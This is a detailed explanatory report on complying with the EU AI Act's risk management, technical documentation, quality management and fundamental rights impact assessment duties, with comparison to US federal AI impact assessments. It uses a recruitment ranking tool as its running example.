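Much of this approach comes from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. It requires a manufacturer to analyse hazards, evaluate and control the risks, judge the overall residual risk and keep collecting information after the sale. prEN 18228 follows nearly the same sequence and takes its definition of a risk management file from the European edition of ISO 14971. Its definitions of hazard and residual risk come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide to writing safety standards.

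A maker of AI-based medical devices should therefore recognise most of the process. According to VDE, the main addition is that the provider must assess possible violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination or intrusions into privacy, and set criteria for when such risks are acceptable. The draft also has a separate clause on testing.

prEN 18228 has no heading that matches the benefit-risk analysis in ISO 14971. Under ISO 14971, if a medical device's residual risk fails the manufacturer's criteria, the manufacturer can still accept the risk if an analysis shows that the medical benefits outweigh it. A patient may reasonably accept a dangerous treatment for a more dangerous disease. Article 9 does not mention benefits. The firm could try to defend a biased ranking by pointing to the hours it saves recruiters, but it would find little support in Article 9 or prEN 18228. The comparison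 with medicine is also poor, because the employer would get the benefit while the applicants carried the risk.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The final Article 9 applies the same steps to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A lawnmower manufacturer can count injuries, compare them with those from earlier models and aim for a lower rate, but it is much less clear that a company can manage discrimination or a loss of privacy this way. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the proposed AI Act and the Commission's draft request for standards both linked standards to fundamental rights without explaining the relationship.

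Beyond the lack of guidance, the objection is that product safety usually accepts some accidents and tries to make them rare, while a right belongs to each person. Treating a thousand other people fairly does not compensate someone who loses a job because of their age. The draft's reference to the current values of society is also awkward. Rights often protect people whom most of society is content to disadvantage, so a widely accepted practice can still be unlawful.

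The document addresses this in its definitions and in Annex C, which deals with fundamental rights. It borrows a definition of harm and extends it to include interference with a right, even if the interference causes no injury or loss. Under this definition, reading someone's personal data without consent is a harm even if the person never finds out. A note adds that severity does not have to be a number.

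The draft also distinguishes between *absolute rights*, which the law does not allow anyone to limit, and *qualified rights*, which it allows interference with under certain conditions. It separately identifies rights that private companies have an enhanced legal responsibility to protect, for example under data protection or anti-discrimination law. Annex C covers these differences in protection and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences.

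This deals well with the complaint that product-safety methods recognise only physical injury. It is less convincing on what risk a provider may accept. No level of interference with an absolute right is acceptable, yet no provider can show that the probability of interference is zero. With a qualified right, the provider must first ask whether the law permits the interference, then how often it happens. Equality law determines whether the ranking tool may put older applicants at a 1.4-point disadvantage, and the firm's own 2-point limit cannot make that lawful. Annex C is also marked "informative", so it offers guidance but adds no requirements.

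A provider would do well to answer the legal question for each right in its file before it estimates any probabilities. It can then use the product-safety method to find problems, reduce them and keep the evidence. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) see a similar role for technical standards, which they consider important for encouraging best practices in AI governance.

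People also disagree about who should write such rules. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, criticised the lack of public access to the agendas and minutes of the committee responsible for the AI standards. The Ombudsman considered this a significant issue because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

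### When the standard might count

prEN 18228 does not yet give anyone a presumption of conformity. The committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. The next stage was the enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. iTeh Standards gives 7 May 2026 as its starting date.

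Each country set its own period for comments. Sweden's standards body, SIS (2026), accepted them until 1 July and Finland's, SFS (2026), until 9 July. Germany's DIN withdrew its first, English-only edition of the draft, then ran a public enquiry on a German and English edition from 11 September to 11 November. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced a result by early December.

The only standard referenced in the Official Journal so far is a different one, EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the reference to 14 October 2026. Headlines about the "first harmonised standard" for high-risk AI, such as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), could mislead a provider. The presumption of conformity extends only to what a standard covers,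 so a good quality management system does not prove that a provider assessed its product's risks properly.

EN 18286 offers a rough guide to timing. It failed its first enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, as ETUC reported. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised version on 12 July, and the Commission published its reference three months later. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18228. If the Commission again took three months, the reference would appear in early July 2027, five months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. A failed vote could use up most of those five months.

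CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary rule that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, which might speed up publication. But the committee would then leave the comments for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that people had already pointed out.

The committee also plans a checklist for AI risk management, according to a list of future documents from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The checklist would be a technical report, which offers guidance but creates no presumption of conformity. Until a reference for prEN 18228 appears, a provider can use the draft only as a model.

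### Common failures in a risk assessment

Article 9 does not apply until December 2027, so no authority has enforced it yet. The mistakes to look for can therefore be identified only from the wording of the article and the draft standard.

The most serious mistake in a risk assessment is writing the criteria after seeing the results. If a provider measures a gap of 2.4 percentage points between age groups and then sets its limit at 2.5, the file will look complete, but the system could not have failed the test. Dates and version histories can expose this. A provider may have a good reason to change a limit, such as new research on age bias. It should then keep the old limit in the file, record the reason for the new one and test again with fresh data.

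Other mistakes are easier to make in good faith:

- The provider assesses the danger to itself. Fines and bad publicity belong in a company's general risk register. The scope of prEN 18228 excludes risks faced by organisations, and Article 9 is about harm to people.
- The file has one rating for the whole system and no decision on individual hazards, or it has a decision on every hazard and nothing on their combined effect.
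- A warning in the manual takes the place of a feasible change to the design.
- The tests miss the hazard. If older people make up 4% of a test set, a tool can be right 95% of the time overall and still be wrong about four in ten of them.
- The provider lists a control without checking that it works. "A recruiter reviews every ranking" means little if nobody has measured how often recruiters change one.
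- The sales team knows that customers use the product to choose people for redundancy, but the risk file covers only recruitment.
- The last entry dates from the week of the launch, although the provider has since retrained the model and received two years of complaints.

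## Technical documentation and quality records in the EU

The risk assessment is part of the technical documentation. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw up this documentation before the system goes on sale, keep it up to date, and make it clear enough for authorities and notified bodies to check. A folder of 4,000 unlabelled test logs would not meet this requirement, because an outsider could not tell what the logs showed.

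### The nine points of Annex IV

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine points, each of which applies as far as it is relevant to the system. The examples in the last column are for the tool that shows recruiters the five best candidates.

| Point | What the provider describes | Evidence for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, hardware and software, user interface, instructions for use | Version number, screenshots, the recruitment programs it connects to, the current manual |
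| 2. Development | Design, data, human oversight, testing, cybersecurity | Dataset records, design decisions, signed and dated test reports |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Results by age group, CV formats that the tool reads badly |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why the metrics suit this system | A short argument for each metric |
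| 5. Risk management | The risk management system under Article 9 | The risk management file, or a detailed description that refers to it |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | A version history with dates, reasons and the tests repeated |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the provider's own solutions | Standards with their editions, and an explanation for each requirement they leave uncovered |
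| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The signed declaration |
| 9. Performance after sale | The system for evaluating it | The post-market monitoring plan |

Most of the work is in point 2. For each training dataset, the provider records where the data came from, how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data, and the dataset's main characteristics. Suppose the firm trained its tool on 300,000 old applications from four employers and used "was hired" as the label for a good candidate. The dataset record should state this because the label reflects the judgement of past recruiters, including any prejudice they had against older people, which a reader could not detect from the number of applications alone.

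Point 2 also covers the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system is built to optimise. It includes test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The signature identifies someone who can answer questions about the test.

A firm that builds on another company's general-purpose model must describe how it used or modified the model, but it may know little about the model's training data. Article 53 requires providers of such models to give these firms enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, although many open-source models are exempt. The firm can fill part of the gap by testing the finished tool.

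The note under point 4 should explain why the firm chose its metrics, because a useless tool can score well on a上 poorly chosen one. Suppose a vacancy attracts 200 applicants, of whom four are suitable. A tool that rejected everyone would be right about 196 of them, an accuracy of 98%, but it would find none of the suitable people. A better metric is how many of the four reach the top five. The firm also needs a metric for the gap between age groups.

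Point 6 covers changes already made to the system, while point 2 also covers changes the provider has planned. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it beforehand and described it in the technical documentation. A firm that expects to retrain its tool every quarter can therefore document the method, the data it will use and the limits within which performance must stay. A statement that the firm may improve the model from time to time would be too vague to rely on.

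Point 7 will be longer than many providers expect. A provider that has applied no harmonised standards must describe in detail how it met each of the Act's product requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. For now, providers have to do this for every product requirement, even if they apply EN 18286. That standard covers the quality management system, which a different section of the Act requires.

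### The simplified form for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and meet a financial limit, may supply the Annex IV information in simplified form. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps. ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the change, describes these in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) as companies with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. A software firm with 300 staff and €60 million in turnover was too big for the simplified form under the original Act but can now use it. A subsidiary of a large group usually cannot, because the group's staff and turnover count too.

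Under the Act, a firm that chooses simplified documentation must use the form the Commission designs. The form changes how the firm presents information but not its underlying duties, so a company of twelve people still has to test its ranking tool for age bias and keep the report.

Notified bodies must accept the simplified technical documentation form in a conformity assessment. This helps small makers of medical devices more than small makers of recruitment software, who assess their own products without a notified body. Article 11 does not require market surveillance authorities to accept the form, so a firm that uses it should keep the underlying records in good order in case an authority asks for more.

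### Event logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and deployer. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems decide what to record. For the ranking tool, a useful entry would give the time, the software version, the vacancy, the ranking and whether the recruiter changed it.

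Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty for the logs they control. If a council runs the tool on its own servers, it may hold all the logs.

Some patterns take longer than six months to appear. It might take two years of vacancies to show that people returning from parental leave are ranked low, and the early logs could be gone by then. Keeping every applicant's details for longer could breach data protection law. The firm could instead calculate monthly statistics, such as the share of each age group that reached the shortlist, and keep those after deleting the individual entries.

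### Instructions for use

The instructions for use are the part of the file that a deployer receives. Article 13 requires them to be concise, complete, correct and clear. Their contents include:

- the system's intended purpose, and the provider's contact details
- the level of accuracy to expect, the metrics behind it and the conditions that could change it
- circumstances in which intended use or foreseeable misuse could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
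- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people
- the human oversight measures, and help with interpreting the output
- the computing resources and maintenance the system needs
- how to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant

Instructions can be hard to keep both concise and complete. A personnel officer in a small council will not read 90 pages before opening the first shortlist. The firm might put the main limits and oversight steps on two pages at the front and the detailed results in an annex.

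### The post-market monitoring plan

The technical documentation must include the monitoring plan required by Article 72, so the provider must write the plan before the first sale. The provider must actively collect and analyse data, so a promise to investigate complaints would not be enough.

A plan for the ranking tool could include a quarterly check. Employers would send the firm shortlisting rates by age group, where the law lets them collect this data, and a named employee would compare the rates with those from the tests. If the gap exceeded 2 percentage points in two consecutive quarters, the firm would reopen the risk assessment. The plan should also cover employers that send no data, since those with the worst results may have the least reason to share them.

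The AI Act originally set a February 2026 deadline for a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan, but the Commission's Omnibus proposal sought to replace the template with guidance. A provider can write most of the plan without either, because the data sources, the responsible people and the triggers for action depend on its own product.

### The declaration of conformity and the ten-year rule

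Once the conformity assessment is complete, the provider signs the *EU declaration of conformity* required by Article 47. This short document identifies the system and the provider, states that the system complies with the Act, lists any harmonised standards used, and gives the signatory's name and function. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance, even if a notified body was involved.

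Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the declaration and any decisions by a notified body for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If the firm first sells the tool in December 2027, it must keep the file until December 2037. If it releases a substantially new version in 2030, the safe course is to keep that version's file until 2040. Member states decide how the documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt.

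The list of items that must be kept for ten years covers documents and does not mention old models or training data. An expert who wants to repeat a test in 2035 may therefore find the signed report but not the system that was tested. Storing each released model with its test scripts would largely solve this. Training data are harder to keep because they may contain personal information that the firm has to delete. The dataset record then becomes the main evidence of what the data contained.

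### Tracing one claim back to its hazard

These records are much more useful when they refer to one another. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, defines *traceability* as the "ability to trace the history of the AI system", including its specification, development, testing and monitoring. The simplest way to check traceability is to pick a figure in the instructions for use and follow it back through the records.

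Suppose version 2.3 of the ranking tool comes with a statement about age. The firm's first test, on 2,000 pairs of CVs, failed. It then retrained the tool and fixed the size of a new test in advance, at 8,000 fresh pairs. The links could look like this:

| Record | Contents | Link to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use, version 2.3 | The tool shortlisted the younger version of a CV 1.4 percentage points more often than the older one | Test report T-41 |
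| Test report T-41, signed 14 September 2027 | In 8,000 pairs, the tool shortlisted only the younger version 296 times and only the older version 184 times; 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9 points | Requirement R-12 |
| Requirement R-12, approved 2 June 2027 | The whole confidence interval must lie below 2 points | Hazard H-07 |
| Hazard H-07 | The training data contain few CVs from people over fifty, so the tool may rank them too low | Risk management file |

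A reader can recalculate the figure as (296 − 184) / 8,000 = 1.4%. The dates show that the firm set the limit before the test. The report should also identify the software version and the test data. The failed report on 2,000 pairs should stay in the file, with a note on what changed afterwards.

Tracing the records in the other direction, starting from a hazard, is just as useful. Someone who starts with hazard H-07 should find a requirement, a test and, if some risk remains, a statement to deployers. If a hazard has no requirement attached, the firm may have listed it and then forgotten it.

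The links break easily. If the firm releases version 2.4 without updating the manual, the 1.4-point figure describes a version that customers no longer use. The firm can also claim more in its marketing than the evidence supports. T-41 would not support a brochure that promised "equal treatment at every age", because the test found a gap. It also would not support any claim about career breaks, because the paired CVs differed only in signs of age.

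A complete chain shows where a number came from, but the test may still be poor. If all 8,000 pairs were for office jobs, the result would reveal little about how the tool ranks nurses or bus drivers.

### The quality management system

Article 17 requires the provider to run a *quality management system*, which is a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for doing all this work consistently. The technical documentation covers one AI system, while the quality management system covers the organisation that makes it. For example, the technical documentation contains the result of the age test, and the quality management system requires a tester to complete such a test before every release and names the person who can stop a release that fails.

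The article lists thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design and testing, data management, risk management, post-market monitoring, reporting of serious incidents, record-keeping and a statement of who is accountable for what. The provider may scale the system to the size of its organisation, as long as the system stays rigorous enough to ensure compliance. At a firm of eight people, one person may hold several roles and the procedures may fit into a short manual.

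### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286 is the European standard for this quality management system. Sources give different approval dates because the standard went through several stages. According to CEN, the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, so CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert gives 12 July, the date of the adoption that followed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirms that the standard had been published by 30 July.

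CEN-CENELEC was already calling EN 18286 a harmonised standard before October, but providers gained a presumption of conformity from it only that month. The legal effect came from Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert lists as the act that put the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Training material from the summer is out of date on this point. For example, the slides for the British standards body BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) list the standard as neither published nor cited.

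The October 2025 draft gives a fair idea of the standard's approach, though the committee later revised the text. It defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. According to a note in the draft, ISO 9001, the general quality standard, also includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, recruitment software that ranks older applicants too low would be of poor quality even if employers were very happy with it.

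After clauses on management responsibility, staff competence and resources, the draft follows a product from its first design to its monitoring in use. It has separate clauses on verification, data, product documentation, suppliers, changes and serious incidents. Two definitions should influence how a provider keeps its records:

- *Verification* means confirming through objective evidence that the system fulfils specified requirements. For risks to fundamental rights, this can include consulting the people who may be affected, testing in real-world conditions and asking independent experts to review the work.
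- A *complaint* is a statement that the system breaks the rules or has caused harm, and the definition does not limit it to customers. An email from a rejected applicant would count, even though the firm's customer is the employer.

The draft also lets a provider show that it meets each product requirement by using referenced harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or its own technical solution. A firm can therefore set up an EN 18286 system now, with its own method for measuring age bias, and replace that method if a suitable standard appears.

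According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each harmonised standard has an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. A provider should therefore read the annex to EN 18286 before citing the standard in its declaration.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies can have an outside body certify them against it, and some buyers ask for the certificate. The standard does not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Official Journal contains no reference to it.

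The Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard for that reason. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in general, including its own objectives, whereas Article 17 of the Act is about whether a particular provider's products meet the law.

Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the draft, that a harmonised standard may not leave a provider free to make arbitrary decisions, such as which controls to choose from the list in ISO/IEC 42001. If two firms can hold the same certificate after choosing different controls, an authority cannot infer from the certificate that either meets a given legal requirement. According to BSI's comparison, neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 supplies the compliance strategy that Article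 17 calls for, including a plan for conformity assessment.

A provider with only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must therefore still prove its compliance itself, but the work behind the certificate can help. A certified firm probably already has document control, internal audits and assigned responsibilities. An annex in the draft of EN 18286 matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so the firm can use it to find what is missing. The firm can also list ISO/IEC 42001 under point 7 of Annex IV as another standard it applied, and explain which requirement each part helps to meet.

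### What the documentation costs

Estimates of the cost of Annex IV documentation are scarce. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), an article on an AI news site, attributes to the Commission an estimate that complying with the Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 in costs per system for certain high-risk systems. Documentation accounts for only part of that, so the range is a poor guide to the cost of an Annex IV file.

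Costs per system can also be misleading because a provider sets up one quality management system for all its products. A firm with ten high-risk systems spreads that expense across all ten, while a start-up with a single product bears the full expense for that one. The extra cost will also be lower for a medical device maker that already has a quality system than for a software firm that has never kept signed test reports.

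Gathering the evidence will probably take more effort than writing it up. If an employee of the ranking firm spent three minutes checking each of the 8,000 pairs of CVs, the work would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Writing up the result might take two days. Checking a random sample of 800 pairs would take only 40 hours, but the report would then have to explain the sampling and state how many faulty pairs the firm found.

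Documentation also costs less when it is written during development. A developer can note in a few minutes why the team dropped graduation years from the model, but if nobody records the reason and the developer leaves, the firm may have to rebuild the old version three years later to find out. The first files for new Annex III systems are not due until December 2027, so figures on their actual cost and completeness will not be available until providers have produced them.

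## The fundamental rights impact assessment by EU deployers

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to write their own fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It covers the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. The legislators explain in the preamble that deployers know the setting best and may notice risks that the provider did not foresee. For example, the firm can test its ranking tool on 8,000 pairs of CVs without knowing who applies for jobs at a particular city council, or how closely the council's recruiters will check a shortlist.

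### Who must write one

The amended text of Article 27, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, covers:

- public bodies, such as councils and benefits agencies
- private organisations that provide public services, for example in education, healthcare, social services or housing
- any organisation that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance

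Public bodies and private providers of public services need a FRIA for every high-risk use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. A municipal water company therefore doesn't need one for AI that serves as a safety component of the water supply. Banks and insurers need one only for the credit and insurance uses in Annex III, which don't include detecting financial fraud or pricing car insurance. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, needs no FRIA.

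Most private employers do not have to write a FRIA. A supermarket chain could run 100 times as many applications through the ranking tool as the council does without needing one, although a rejected applicant loses just as much. The chain must still follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the tool and tell applicants about its use. A bank needs a FRIA for its credit scoring but normally not for its recruitment software.

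A private hospital that treats public patients would be safer writing a FRIA even if it used the tool to hire accountants, because Article 27 refers to the kind of organisation and not to the job the AI does. The hospital could argue that accounting is not a public service, which makes this a harder case.

The exemption for older systems also applies to the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so a bank that keeps using an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2026 may never have to write one for it.

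### The six elements

Article 27(1) lists what the assessment must contain. The council in the table fills about 120 vacancies a year and receives 6,000 applications, 1,500 of them from people over fifty. The last column refers to the *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), which the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

| Element | What the council could write | What its DPIA may already contain |
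|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which it will use the system | The tool proposes five candidates per vacancy. A recruiter reads their CVs and ten others before inviting anyone | Most of this description |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | Three years, about 120 vacancies a year | The duration and scale of the data processing |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, especially those over fifty, disabled people and people with career breaks | A list of the people whose data it uses, perhaps without the groups most at risk |
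| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | About 21 fewer older applicants shortlisted each year | Risks to privacy, and sometimes discrimination |
| (e) Human oversight, following the instructions for use | Two trained recruiters can overrule the tool and must record why | Some of this, if the DPIA covers automated decisions |
| (f) Measures if the risks occur, including internal governance and complaints | The head of personnel can suspend the tool. A named officer answers complaints within 14 days, and a recruiter rereads the CVs | Measures to protect data, but often no complaints procedure for the AI |

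The figure of 21 comes from applying the 1.4-point gap in the firm's instructions for use to the council's 1,500 older applicants. Based on the firm's confidence interval, the number could be between roughly 13 and 29. Article 27 requires the council to take the provider's information into account. The council should also check whether that information fits its own vacancies, such as those for gardeners and care workers.

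Sometimes the provider lacks the information too. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose model, and warns that gaps in the model supplier's disclosures can make it hard for the deployer to oversee the system. The council should ask for the missing test results before it signs the contract, when it has the most leverage.

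A deployer could complete all six elements without naming any right, because element (d) refers only to "specific risks of harm". *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) similarly argues that Article 27 implements the assessment of rights only indirectly. The paper's list of the assessment's contents is unsuitable as a template because it includes environmental considerations, which the final article does not require. The council can name the rights by writing the relevant one next to each harm, for example "non-discrimination on grounds of age" next to the 21 lost places.

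Article 27 also differs from the provider's duties under Article 9 by setting no test of acceptable residual risk. The council could accurately describe serious discrimination, complete the FRIA and start using the tool, although equality law might then stop its use.

### Notifying the authority and keeping the assessment current

After completing the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed official template. For a bank's credit scoring, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment, so a deployer could start using the system the day after submitting it. Deployers may be exempt from notification when an authority has authorised a system under an emergency procedure, for example to protect public security or people's lives.

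The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. The council could reuse much of its work if it bought the tool for a second department, but would need to check that the second department's applicants and recruiters were comparable.

If the deployer considers that any of the six elements has changed, it must update the information. For the council, this could happen if it began using the tool for promotions or had one recruiter do the work of two. Article 27 sets no review date and does not specify whether the deployer must notify the authority again. Sending the authority the new version would take little effort and avoid a dispute later.

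*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) goes further, recommending that organisations track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints during use, and update the assessment after any material change in the model, provider or context. This is sensible even for a deployer aiming only for the legal minimum, because without such records it is unlikely to notice that its FRIA is out of date.

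### Reusing a data protection impact assessment

The council probably needs a DPIA for the ranking tool anyway. Under the original Article 27(4), the FRIA had to "complement" an existing DPIA. The law firm Freshfields still describes the rule this way, but the European Union replaced that wording in the Digital Omnibus. A deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA.

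It is often safer for deployers to copy the relevant text from their data protection impact assessment (DPIA) into the fundamental rights impact assessment than to refer to it. Organisations do not routinely send their DPIAs to an authority, so a reference to "section 3.2 of our DPIA" could leave the market surveillance authority without the text it needs.

A DPIA also starts from personal data and can miss people who never provide any. If the tool's upload page does not work with screen readers, a blind applicant may give up before submitting a CV. The council would hold no data about that person, but its FRIA should cover the harm.

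Standard forms may make the two assessments easier to combine. On 14 April 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft DPIA template with predefined fields, according to *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (Liebermann, 2026). Catalonia's network of data protection officers already offers a combined *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. It begins with one description of the project, the data and the AI system, followed by separate checks of whether the organisation needs each assessment. The template is 64 pages long, so it takes time to complete, but it may save a council from writing the same information twice.

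### The official template

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps implement the Act, must supply the template. It published a draft on 16 November 2026, with an explanatory notice on who needs a FRIA and when. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the draft as a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1). The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) contributed to the draft.

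The announcement mentions questions but no rating scales, and it does not say whether deployers answer in free text. Article 27 requires descriptions and measures but no score. A council preparing now should therefore write its reasons in full sentences and treat any ratings as an addition.

The draft template may still change. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and gave deployers until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test it on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

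### A method tried on real projects

Deployers need help assessing risks as well as completing the form. FRA (2025) found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to systematically assess risks to fundamental rights. The report draws on FRA's interviews with providers, deployers and AI experts in several EU countries, including Germany and Ireland.

In 2025 the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, published an assessment method it had developed with the law professor Alessandro Mantelero, together with real projects on which organisations had tried it. The projects involved predicting which students might drop out, supporting decisions about staff, planning cancer treatment from medical images, and providing a voice assistant for older people. Mantelero's earlier article, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), traced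 the origins of Article 27 and proposed the key elements of a template.

The trials showed that organisations could use the method to identify the rights at stake, rate the risks and rate them again after choosing safeguards. They are weaker evidence that the ratings were right, because testing that would require comparing the ratings with the harm that occurred once the systems were in use. The organisations also had expert help, which a small council may not have.

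APDCAT has since released free software for the method. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the software rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

Mantelero also wrote a guide for researchers with EU funding, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026). According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the guide rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. The words "Commission rights method" in that headline could mislead deployers, because the guide carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance.

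*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, may suit public authorities better. It divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. A deployer that uses any of these methods must still submit the AI Office's template.

### The danger of form-filling

The main criticism of the FRIA is that deployers assess their own plans and do not have to publish the result. The council's personnel department wants the tool, may already have paid for it and writes the assessment. The preamble encourages deployers to involve representatives of the people affected, but Article 27 does not require it. A department could therefore easily fill the assessment's six boxes with phrases copied from the supplier's manual. ECNL and the Danish Institute had this danger in mind. Their guide aims at meaningful governance rather than a formal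 compliance exercise, according to CADE Project's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

Some FRIA findings are public, so the complaint about secrecy is only partly right. Public authorities must register their use of Annex III systems in the EU database, and under Annex VIII of the Act their entry must include a summary of the FRIA's findings. The Omnibus left this requirement in place. A journalist could therefore read the council's summary, though not the full assessment. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section and need no summary. Banks and insurers acting on their own behalf do not have to register their use.

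Defenders of the system can point out that authorities have access to the documentation. The market surveillance authority receives the completed template from every deployer that has to notify it. Under the amended Article 77, a public body that enforces fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can obtain documents through that authority if it needs them for its work. If the authority doesn't have the documents, it must request them from the provider or deployer without undue delay. The equality body also keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the deployer directly.

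This should deter a deployer from writing nothing or something plainly false. It is less likely to improve a bland assessment, because Article 27 does not require anyone to read what deployers submit. The penalties are also uncertain. Article 99(4) sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of deployers' duties under Article 26 but does not list Article 27, so the penalty for a missing FRIA depends mainly on national law. Each member state decides how far it fines its own public bodies.

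*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that regulators, workers' representatives and affected communities need enough information to test whether safeguards work in practice. At present, an equality body that reads the council's public summary can ask for the rest of the FRIA. A bank publishes no summary, so the same body would probably ask for the bank's FRIA only after a rejected borrower complained.

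## The AI impact assessment in US federal agencies

The closest US counterpart to the FRIA is the AI impact assessment, which a federal agency must complete before it deploys high-impact AI. A FRIA describes whom a system could harm and how the deployer would respond. For the AI impact assessment, the agency must also examine the system's data, estimate its costs and savings, have a colleague review the assessment, and have an official sign to accept the risk.

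Suppose a federal agency buys the ranking tool to help fill 400 posts a year from 40,000 applications. Its officials mainly interview the people the tool shortlists, so the use is high-impact. Some agencies may now decide that similar tools are not high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's human resources agency advised in August that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. That advice fits a tool that officials consult after reading the applications better than one that determines which applications they read.

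### The seven minimum practices

The impact assessment is one of seven practices that section 4 of M-25-21 makes compulsory for high-impact AI. The agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks
2. complete the AI impact assessment
3. monitor the AI for declining performance, security problems and harm to privacy or civil rights
4. train the people who operate it, periodically and on that specific system
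5. provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm
6. give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take their comments into account

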